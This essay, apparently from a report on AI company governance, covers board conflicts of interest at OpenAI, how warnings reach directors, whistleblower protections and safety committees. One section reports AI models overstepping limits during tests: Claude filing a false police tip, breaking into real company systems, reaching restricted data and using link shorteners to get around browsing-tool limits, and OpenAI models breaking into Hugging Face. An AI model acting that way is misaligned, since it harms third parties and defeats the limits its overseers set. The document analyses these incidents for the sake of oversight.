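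The Journal also reported that Altman proposed an OpenAI investment of about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times the previous one. The deal would have given OpenAI about 1.4% of Helion and raised the value of Altman's stake, on paper, from under $2 billion to about $10 billion. He was formally recused from the decision. Some employees doubted the technology, and some avoided an internal channel about the deal because they feared a court might read their messages.

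OpenAI declined to invest, so perhaps the safeguards worked. It's unclear how much credit the board deserves, since employees had objected too. Altman had also asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Recusal at OpenAI doesn't cover such a request, even though an investor who wants to stay on good terms with its chief executive may find it hard to refuse.

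Altman's part in the Reddit deal was more open. He joined the negotiations in 2024 while he held a large stake in Reddit. He testified that the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context, and that the board was to approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". That is a loose use of "recusal", because a negotiator influences most of the terms before the board sees them. Reddit's shares rose by about 10% after the announcement, a gain of about $60 million on a $600 million stake.

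### Cerebras and the other directors

Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo and Sutskever, four of the six members of OpenAI's board before Altman's dismissal, have been investors in Cerebras. Cerebras listed all four on its website, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties to semiconductor*. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) reported Brockman's testimony that he owned Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company. If all four had held shares when a Cerebras deal came before the 2023 board, only Toner and McCauley could have voted on it without that conflict.

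OpenAI signed its current contract with Cerebras in December 2025, after its board had grown. Of the people with known stakes in Cerebras, only Altman and D'Angelo were still among OpenAI's seven directors.

In return for its business, OpenAI also got the right to buy 33.4 million Cerebras shares in stages, for almost nothing. At the IPO price of $185, they would be worth about $6.2 billion. Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) put the full stake at about 10% of the company. OpenAI gets all of the shares only if it buys far more computing than it has committed to. The first 4.5 million, worth about $825 million at the IPO price, became available when OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion in January. These terms make it harder to argue that OpenAI's leaders gave its money away to help their own investments, but they don't show whether another supplier would have been better.

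Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth about $30 billion, or roughly 3.5% of the company at its $852 billion valuation. If OpenAI overpaid Cerebras, he would profit only if he owned more than 3.5% of Cerebras. His ties to Altman may matter more. In 2017 Altman gave him a share of the Altman family office, worth $10 million at the time. An adviser to Musk warned then that Brockman might have "a greater allegiance to Sam". In 2023 Brockman chaired the board that was supposed to supervise Altman. Asked at the trial whether he was loyal to Altman, he said, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

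Some of OpenAI's current directors also have outside ties. OpenAI lists D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, as independent. D'Angelo's company Quora runs Poe, an app that sells access to OpenAI's models and those of its competitors. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner", according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that Vélez still runs Nubank and Vince still runs BNY. BNY has been an OpenAI customer since 2025. Such ties are not unusual for directors with relevant experience, but whether the directors are independent in each decision depends on how much money is involved.

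### What is still under investigation

The stakes, the contracts and the testimony about recusals are documented, but the evidence for the proposed $500 million investment in Helion comes from press reports. No court has decided the allegations that any of this broke the law, because the jury found only that Musk had sued too late. Altman's lawyers called Molo's questions "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

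The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman on 8 May, before his testimony, that it was investigating whether investments by nonprofits artificially inflate the value of companies in which the nonprofits' leaders hold stakes. It asked for a briefing and documents going back to 2015. The committee noted that after Altman's return, OpenAI's new board had reportedly set up an audit committee to review conflicts, but had not disclosed the details.

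Ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, to scrutinise OpenAI's filings before it goes public. They argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of its shares through pooled investments, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

In California, the coalition Eyes on OpenAI asked Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract under a state law on self-dealing at charities. That law may not fit the case well, since OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation and its for-profit business bought the computing. But the coalition also asked Bonta to compel OpenAI to produce documents, which could show whether Altman and D'Angelo recused themselves. OpenAI could answer much of this criticism by publishing its conflict-of-interest policy and a record of who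 took part in each decision.

### Microsoft's observer seat

A partner's representative can create the same problem without personally owning shares. After the November 2023 crisis, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on its board, which Microsoft executive Dee Templeton took. An observer hears the board's discussions and usually gets the board papers but owes the company no fiduciary duty.

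Dee Templeton's observer seat on OpenAI's board gave Microsoft a way to learn of trouble before the public did, which it had lacked when the board dismissed Altman. But Microsoft was also OpenAI's main supplier of computing and sold competing products. To discuss buying computing elsewhere privately, the directors would have had to ask Templeton to leave.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, saying that the new board had made enough progress that it no longer needed an observer. Antitrust regulators in the United States and Europe were examining the companies' partnership at the time, which probably influenced the decision. American law generally forbids one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies. In January 2025, the US antitrust agencies argued in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that companies should not be able to avoid that ban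 by using observers.

Microsoft remained almost as important to OpenAI after it left the boardroom. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese summary of American press reports, said that 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties, which include major investors that are also suppliers, such as Microsoft.

### Directors who left, and what they took with them

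AI companies recruit directors from a small group of people who understand the technology, and many of them invest in it, work for a competitor or are close to someone who does. Holden Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, when his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to found Anthropic. Reid Hoffman left in March 2023 because he was investing in other AI companies. Jay Kreps may have left Anthropic's board over a similar conflict, if loops is right.

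Companies can also cite a conflict of interest to avoid mentioning a quarrel. When Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, the company said his departure would avoid a future conflict with Tesla's work on AI. At the trial, Zilis described the same events as a "weird halfway breakup" between Musk and the other founders.

Zilis's time on OpenAI's board shows the risk of letting a conflicted director stay. After Musk left, she asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI's founders to keep information flowing, and he said yes. She joined the board in 2020. In July 2022 she told Altman and Brockman that Musk was the father of her twins, and the board decided she could remain. She testified that she did not discuss her board work with Musk, but her colleagues had no good way to check this. By the time she left in March 2023, Musk was starting xAI.

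Departures can cause problems too. Hoffman's and Zilis's departures helped shrink OpenAI's board to the six people who split over Altman. Anthropic's Trust lost Jason Matheny, who stepped down to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Paul Christiano, who took a government job in AI safety. Their departures are part of the reason critics now consider the Trust short of AI expertise.

Recusal lets a board keep a conflicted director's expertise, but it works only while conflicts are occasional. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, left Apple's board in 2009, after Google had begun to compete with Apple in phones and operating systems. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, said Schmidt would otherwise have had to miss larger and larger parts of meetings. A director of an AI company who works for a direct competitor would have to miss part of almost every meeting. A director who owns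 a few shares in a chip maker would need to step aside only occasionally, and a board of nine or eleven members can manage without her when she does.

Altman's stake in Helion is harder to handle. He testified that "a huge percentage" of his time goes into securing energy and computing, so he can't recuse himself from the whole subject and still do his job. He left Helion's board in March 2026, which ended his duty to its shareholders, but he kept his shares. Selling them would remove the conflict and let OpenAI keep using his knowledge of energy, but a third of a private company with no revenue is hard to sell at a good price. If he keeps them, OpenAI's directors could have someone who doesn't report to him compare Helion with other suppliers before he recommends it.

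## How news of danger reaches the board

Directors usually hear of a danger only if an employee notices it and several managers pass the news up. Until then, they can't ask about it the way they can ask an outside consultant what electricity should cost.

In December 2015 an engineer at Boeing asked colleagues by email whether MCAS, a new flight-control system on the 737 MAX airliner, was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It was, because MCAS pushed the plane's nose down when one sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing kept the design, and false sensor readings set off the system on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. A House committee later published the email.

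To reach the directors, the engineer's question would have had to go through a team leader, the head of the 737 programme, the head of the airliner division and the chief executive. If each of them passed on 80% of the warnings they received, about 41% would have reached the directors (0.8^4). Warnings can be lost this way even if everyone is honest. The team leader may think a colleague has already checked, and the chief executive may want to wait until he can present a solution along with the problem.

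Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, tried to bypass the chain of command. In June 2018 he told the head of the programme that pressure to build planes faster made him hesitate to put his own family on one. He had retired by the time of the first crash, after which he wrote to the chief executive and, in February 2019, to the directors. The second plane crashed three weeks later. Pierson was worried about assembly, not MCAS, so acting on his letter might not have prevented the crash. But the letter gave the directors a reason to ask about safety themselves.

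### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) shows how the obvious remedy, a stricter and more independent board, can backfire.

In one model, a board advises and monitors the chief executive. The chief executive learns something about a project and decides whether to tell the directors. If he does, they can give him better advice, but they also monitor him more closely and are more likely to make the decision themselves. He dislikes this because he wants a somewhat different project from the one that is best for shareholders. A more independent board interferes more once it knows the facts, so he has more reason to withhold them.

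In a simplified version with invented numbers, the chief executive gains 2 points from good advice and loses 10 when the board overrules him. A board that doesn't know the facts overrules him 10% of the time, whether it is friendly or strict. Once it knows the facts, a friendly board overrules him 20% of the time and a strict one 50%.

| | Friendly board | Strict board |
|---|---|---|
| Extra expected cost of telling it | 1 | 4 |
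| Value of its advice | 2 | 2 |
| What he does | Tells it | Keeps quiet |
| How often it overrules him | 20% | 10% |

The strict board ends up overruling the CEO half as often as the friendly one, and it is less informed when it does. Shareholders may do best with a board that is just friendly enough for the CEO to keep sharing information, which here means one that overrules him less than 30% of the time when it knows the facts.

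The argument for a friendly board applies better to strategy than to danger. A chief executive considering a new factory wants the board's advice, but one hiding a defect may not. If he doesn't, he gains nothing by telling even a friendly board, and making the board friendlier only weakens it. The model also assumes that directors have no other source of information. That was roughly the position of OpenAI's directors in 2022 and 2023, when they complained that they kept learning important facts by accident.

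### What the law expects of directors

The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million to settle charges over payments to doctors. A Delaware judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure they have a system for learning about such problems. Delaware's supreme court turned this into two tests in 2006. As LexPlug's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* summarises them, directors breach the duty if they "utterly fail" to set up any reporting system for central risks, or if they have a system but consciously ignore its warnings.

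Both tests are hard to meet because shareholders have to show not just carelessness but bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019). *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), by the law firm Jones Day, repeats an old description of the claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". But a breach counts as disloyalty, so a company's charter can't free directors from paying damages for it.

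A case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell tested the first part of the duty. Blue Bell sold only ice cream, so contamination was about the worst thing that could happen to it. According to VanHofwegen's case brief, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, its managers received ten reports of listeria, a bacterium that can kill, in the year before an outbreak, and those reports supposedly never reached the board. They don't appear in the minutes of that year's board meetings, though the directors did receive some favourable news about food safety.

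In February 2015, health officials found listeria in Blue Bell's products. The directors discussed it only after the company had begun a limited recall, and they left the response to management. Three people died, and Blue Bell eventually recalled all its products, as Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) recounts.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019), writing for a unanimous supreme court, reversed a lower court's dismissal of the shareholders' lawsuit. The company had safety manuals, inspectors visited its plants, and managers briefed the board on operations. Strine reasoned that the manuals and inspections helped managers but gave the directors no way to learn about food safety. The board had no committee for it, no schedule for discussing it and no rule about what managers had to report. The case later settled for $60 million.

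Boeing's directors were in a similar position before the first crash. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), they heard regularly about production rates, costs and competition with Airbus, but no committee was responsible for the safety of the planes, and the company's internal safety reviewers had no way to report to the board.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the directors that the 737 MAX was safe. In the months before a second 737 MAX crashed, the board held an optional conference call, treated the Lion Air crash largely as a legal and public relations problem, and put off an internal investigation until regulators had finished theirs.

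The judge, Morgan Zurn, let the case go ahead on both tests. The D&O Diary (2021) explains that the first concerned the years before the Lion Air crash, when the board had no system for overseeing safety, and the second concerned the months between the crashes, when the board ignored warnings. Zurn relied heavily on gaps in the board's papers. The law firm Weil (2021) quoted her as saying that if the documents Boeing handed over didn't contain something favourable to the directors, she could infer that it didn't exist. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes that she dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers.

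Boeing set up a safety committee in 2019. In November 2021 its directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, which their insurers paid, and the company promised to add a director with safety expertise and an ombudsman whom engineers could approach. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. A month later, experts appointed by the aviation regulator reported that employees were still confused about how to report safety problems.

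Both judges had to assume that the shareholders' version of events was true, and neither case went to trial, where the directors could have disputed it. The rulings still give boards a useful minimum, which is to put the company's central danger on a regular agenda, require managers to report on it, and record the discussion.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so this law covers their directors. But a board that gets a cheerful safety presentation every quarter would probably pass the first test, because it has a reporting system. If the presentations leave out the bad news, the directors also pass the second test, because they have no warnings to ignore. Blue Bell's directors might have been safe from the lawsuit if managers had presented only the favourable results to a food safety committee. And because shareholders sue to recover the company's losses, the duty does little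 about a danger that mostly hurts other people.

### Theranos and Builder.ai

Theranos claimed it could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its directors in 2014 included former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, a former defence secretary, and several retired senators and military officers. Two of the directors were doctors, but none had run a testing laboratory. The company's own device could do only about a dozen of the tests, often unreliably, and Theranos ran most of the others on ordinary commercial machines.

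A warning did reach one Theranos director. Tyler Shultz, who worked in the company's laboratory, emailed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, in April 2014 about failed quality checks. He also told his grandfather George Shultz, who sat on the board and believed Holmes. George, a former secretary of state, couldn't be expected to judge a dispute about blood chemistry, but he could have asked for an independent laboratory to test the same samples on Theranos's machines and on conventional ones. The test would have cost little, and its results would have been hard to explain away.

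Holmes also held nearly all the votes, so the directors could not have removed her for long. An earlier board had a better chance of removing her. According to John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018), two executives told the directors in 2008 that Holmes's sales forecasts were badly exaggerated. The directors decided to replace her, and she talked them out of it in about two hours. She then dismissed both executives. Carreyrou exposed the faulty tests in the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2015, eighteen months after Tyler Shultz's email.

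Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, said its AI made it easy to build apps. It told creditors that sales were about $180 million in 2023 and $220 million in 2024, but Bloomberg reported that the true figures were closer to $45 million and $55 million. The errors came out in 2025, after the founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, had stepped down as chief executive and the company had brought in auditors to check two years of accounts. In May a lender seized $37 million from the company's bank accounts, and Builder.ai collapsed.

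The directors did not need to understand AI to catch this. When sales are reported at four times their true level, many of the matching customer payments should be missing, and an accountant can find the gap by comparing invoices with bank statements. The *Wall Street Journal* had also given the directors an early reason for suspicion in 2019, when it reported that the company exaggerated how much of its work AI did.

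### Speaking up at AI companies

Former employees should be among a board's best sources, since they know the company and their boss can no longer dismiss them. But OpenAI had made it expensive for them to talk. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who would not sign, expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

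Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. Piper then published company documents from 2023 that contained the provision and had his signature. Perhaps he signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them within days.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that thirteen current and former AI company employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter in June 2024 about confidentiality agreements that stopped them from raising concerns. The signatories wanted an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Platformer complained that they gave few details of what had gone wrong, but people bound by such agreements can disclose little.

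After a major security incident, Leopold Aschenbrenner shared a memo directly with OpenAI's directors about how poorly the company protected its models from spies. He said he "got an official HR warning for sharing the memo with the board", according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for sharing what he considered a harmless planning document with outsiders. The company denied that his security concerns were the reason. Even so, an employee who heard about the warning would hesitate to write to a director.

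Since January 2026, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has barred AI companies from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks if those employees report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

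That gives directors reports of problems that no manager is supposed to filter. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who sees a smaller problem, or a pattern that might lead to a large one, has to guess whether the law covers her. Contractors and engineers outside safety roles get less protection or none.

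### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The limits of this protection became clearer that autumn. OpenAI "failed to detect" its models' July break-in at Hugging Face for several days, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026). OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team.

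*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of the three people fired, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on handling information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

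The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three also denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press.

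OpenAI's account is hard to assess because the company hasn't described the violations. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about sharing them, even with an auditor, and reading an executive's email without permission would be serious. But two of the three had helped investigate an embarrassing failure, and their colleagues will notice that, whatever the true reason. SB 53 would probably not protect Korbak's conversations with METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI.

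The directors could settle much of this without publishing secrets. They could have a lawyer who doesn't work for management compare the evidence with what the researchers were told, then tell the staff the conclusion. Chan's report does not indicate whether any director reviewed the dismissals beforehand.

### How long incidents stay hidden

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions did not rule out filling in forms. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police, who had already marked the tip as spam, called the delay "unacceptable".

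Anthropic made the incident public on 9 October, 83 days after the tip. The company did not notice for the first 72 of those days, so faster reporting rules would have saved at most a week or two. The larger problem was that nobody at Anthropic was looking in the right place.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that a website had restricted, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact. It has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

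Anthropic wrote that it had briefed the White House and notified every agency involved. That statement doesn't mention its directors or the trustees who elect most of them. They may have heard at once, but the public record apparently gives no date. The directors had a personal reason to ask, since Anthropic published its prospectus about two weeks later and they can be liable for what a prospectus leaves out.

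A more serious incident took longer to find. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

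A director who had asked in June whether Claude had ever broken into a real company could therefore have received an honest but false answer, because the executives didn't know either. A friendlier board or a more candid chief executive would not have helped.

### Ways around the chief executive

The cases differ in who exposed the problem and how long it took.

| Company | Early sign | Who exposed the problem | Delay |
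|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Bell | Listeria in tests from 2013 | Health officials | About 2 years |
| Boeing | Engineer's email, December 2015 | Investigators after the first crash | Nearly 3 years |
| Theranos | Employee's email, April 2014 | A newspaper | 18 months |
| Builder.ai | Inflated sales for 2023 | New managers and auditors | Over a year |
| Anthropic | Break-in, January 2026 | Its own staff, preparing files for METR | About 7 months |

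Only at Builder.ai might the directors deserve some of the credit, though boards that catch a danger early rarely make the news.

Directors can hear more by having a risk officer report to them. American rules require the chief risk officer of a large bank to report to both the chief executive and a committee of directors. But the post can sit empty, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank for about eight months of 2022, while the risk that ruined the bank the following March was growing. Enron did have a chief risk officer, and he was supposed to review Fastow's deals. A risk officer whose pay and job depend on the chief executive adds little, so the directors should decide both.

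Anthropic has an officer responsible for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous models. Under the October 2024 version, staff could anonymously report breaches to that officer, who had to tell the board about serious ones. Complaints about the officer could go to a director. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. He understood the models and would have been hard to sideline, but he also had a large stake in the company and had helped decide its strategy.

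The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the case for the split, which is that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. Experts who sit with the engineers will probably notice problems sooner, but they then work for the managers whose product they might delay. Somebody outside those teams therefore still needs to report to the board.

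Outside evaluators have a better record in these incidents. A request from METR led Anthropic to find the fourth break-in before METR had examined any of those transcripts. But evaluators usually see only what management lets them see. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the company may have limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a section on how to select external reviewers and what access they get.

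Financial auditing offers a model for making safety evaluators more independent. Since the Enron scandal, American law has required a listed company's audit committee to hire, pay and oversee the auditor directly. A board could do the same with a safety evaluator and receive the findings before management edits them. The board would still need someone who can tell whether the evaluator tested the right things.

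Staff reports cover a wider range of problems, because employees can notice ones that nobody thought to test for. In a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) found that employees exposed 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most of the employees who gave their names said they had lost their jobs or responsibilities as a result. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied internal hotlines at more than 900 American companies and found that heavier use was associated with about 7% fewer lawsuits and 20% lower settlement costs over the next three years. A healthy culture may explain both the greater number of reports and the fewer lawsuits, but the result is still evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of trouble.

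A second channel can also make the chief executive more open, and it can be fairly unreliable if the directors punish concealment. In the example based on Adams and Ferreira's model, he loses 5 points on average by telling the strict board but gains 2 from its advice, for a net loss of 3. Suppose the board has a chance *r* of hearing the facts from someone else, and then overrules him as often as if he had told it himself. If he stays silent, he loses 1 point when nobody else talks and 5 when somebody does, or 1 + 4*r* on average, so he tells the board if *r* is above 50%. If the directors also punish concealment by taking another 5 points from him when they discover it, his average loss from silence is 1 + 9*r*, and he tells them if *r* is above about 22%.

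SB 53's anonymous reports could bring news of danger to the board, but directors may see them only once a quarter, which is a long time at a company that releases models every few weeks. Officers receive the reports too. The law withholds a report from any officer accused of wrongdoing in it, but the chief executive can still read an employee's warning about his favourite project if the employee doesn't accuse him of anything.

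## Ethics councils and board safety committees

Directors who hear about a danger may still lack the time or technical knowledge to judge it, so many technology companies have given that job to a smaller body. Some chose a council of outside experts, which can usually only advise. Others use a board committee, which can have the power to stop a product.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists five choices a company makes when it creates such a body: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions (and whether they bind the company), and its resources. For an existing body, the main questions these choices raise are who appoints the members, what information they see, what they can block, and whether they can hire their own experts.

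An ethics council or safety committee's power to block a company's decisions depends mostly on its legal structure. A separate organisation can sign a contract that obliges the company to follow its decisions, although a company that ignores them risks only a claim for breach of contract. A group of employees can hardly bind managers who could disband it. A board committee is better placed than either because it uses the board's own authority.

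The only ethics board with binding decisions that Schuett and colleagues knew of in 2023 was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a trust several years in advance, which makes it harder to cut the budget after an unwelcome ruling. But the board doesn't rule on whether Meta should release a product.

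| Body | Members | Time | What it could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council | 8 | Four meetings a year planned | Nothing |
| Axon's ethics board | 11 | Two official meetings a year | Nothing |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 | Part-time work | Decisions about content |

Schuett and colleagues think of an ethics board as an extra layer of defence, but they warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on it. For example, if a company's staff catch 90% of dangerous releases and an ethics board catches half of the rest, together they catch 95%. If the staff relax because the board is there and catch only 80%, the total falls to 90%, the same as the staff caught without the board.

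### Google, Axon and DeepMind

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in late March 2019. Its eight members included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. More than two thousand Google employees signed a petition to remove James, mainly because of her views on transgender rights. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, publicly resigned from the council. Google shut it down about a week after announcing it.

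Google's council failed because of how the company chose its members. The council had no power to block a product, but that did not cause the failure, because it never got as far as giving advice. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company first appoint a formation committee with the time and expertise to choose members. Such a committee might have chosen the same people, but it could have heard the staff's objections before Google announced the names.

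Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board that worked for a while. Axon paid members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, and the Policing Project, a research group at New York University, did research and drafted reports for the board. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon accepted the advice.

In spring 2022 a majority of Axon's ethics board advised against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. He had not consulted the ethics board about this version. Nine of its eleven members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

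Axon's ethics board had expert help and saw at least some products early. It could not veto a plan and had no right to be heard before the company announced one. The members' resignation probably put pressure on Axon, but they could only resign once. Later that year Axon set up a replacement council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI lab, obtained a promise of an ethics board when they sold the lab to Google in 2014, but Google never disclosed who sat on it. The founders then negotiated for years for a legal structure that would give DeepMind more independence and put its most powerful AI under outside oversight. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended without an agreement. Google's review council, made up largely of its executives, would oversee the work instead.

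By then the founders had little leverage, because Google owned the lab and covered its large losses. They had the most leverage before the sale, when they could have asked for written terms on who would choose the overseers and what the overseers could block. Those terms might still have failed, as Ben & Jerry's found with Unilever, but the founders would have had something to enforce.

DeepMind's health business had a better panel. From 2016 its unpaid outside reviewers had considerable access to information, and they could publish their findings and commission their own security audit. DeepMind closed the panel after announcing in 2018 that the business would move into Google, and the reviewers had no power to prevent the closure.

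An internal body can have influence without any of these protections. According to Schuett and colleagues, DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key role in deciding how to release AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Employees can learn what is going on more easily than outsiders, but they have less protection if they oppose something their managers want.

### BP's safety committee

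In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180. BP then appointed an outside panel, led by the former secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007.

The panel's main finding was that BP had confused two kinds of safety. Personal safety means avoiding accidents such as falls and is easy to measure by counting injuries. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment, and a plant can go years without an injury while its process safety gets worse. BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. The directors relied on what managers presented to them, and the panel found a "substantial gulf" between the company's view of its process safety and the reality.

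The panel urged the board to monitor process safety at the refineries and to hire an independent expert to report to it on progress for at least five years. BP appointed Duane Wilson, a panel member. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion separately, also recommended that BP appoint a director with refinery safety experience and put that person on the board's safety committee.

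BP already had such a committee, the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee, made up of non-executive directors. BP's annual reports from the following years describe it as reviewing regular safety reports from management, progress on the Baker panel's recommendations, and Wilson's findings. So the committee had a set agenda and an expert of its own, which Boeing's directors lacked before the 737 MAX crashes.

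On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. A presidential commission blamed the blowout on management failures at BP and its contractors Transocean and Halliburton. The crew had misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed. Managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig that day, partly to praise its seven years without a serious injury.

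Wilson's assignment had covered the five refineries, not the wells. The committee therefore had independent information about refining, where BP had already had a disaster, but depended much more on management for information about offshore drilling. The Chemical Safety Board later found that BP and Transocean had relied heavily on injury figures offshore too, the mistake the Baker panel had described three years earlier.

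No board committee can check a pressure test on one well, and Transocean owned and operated the rig. But the directors could have asked whether the lessons from Texas City also applied to drilling, and hired someone to find out. BP did both afterwards. In November 2010 it gave a board seat to Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors and served on the Baker panel. In 2012 it hired Carl Sandlin as an independent expert on its wells.

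The disaster shows that a committee with authority, regular meetings and an outside expert can still miss the next danger, because it may use all three to address the previous one. A single disaster doesn't prove that the committee was useless, and the refineries may well have become safer under its supervision.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. Four months later it made the committee independent of management. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major models, and the committee could delay a release until the company addressed its concerns.

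The 2025 restructuring strengthened this power. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security. It can halt a release even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds, and its members may consider only the mission when they decide. The Foundation must also notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, whereas Google could dissolve its advisory council without anyone's permission.

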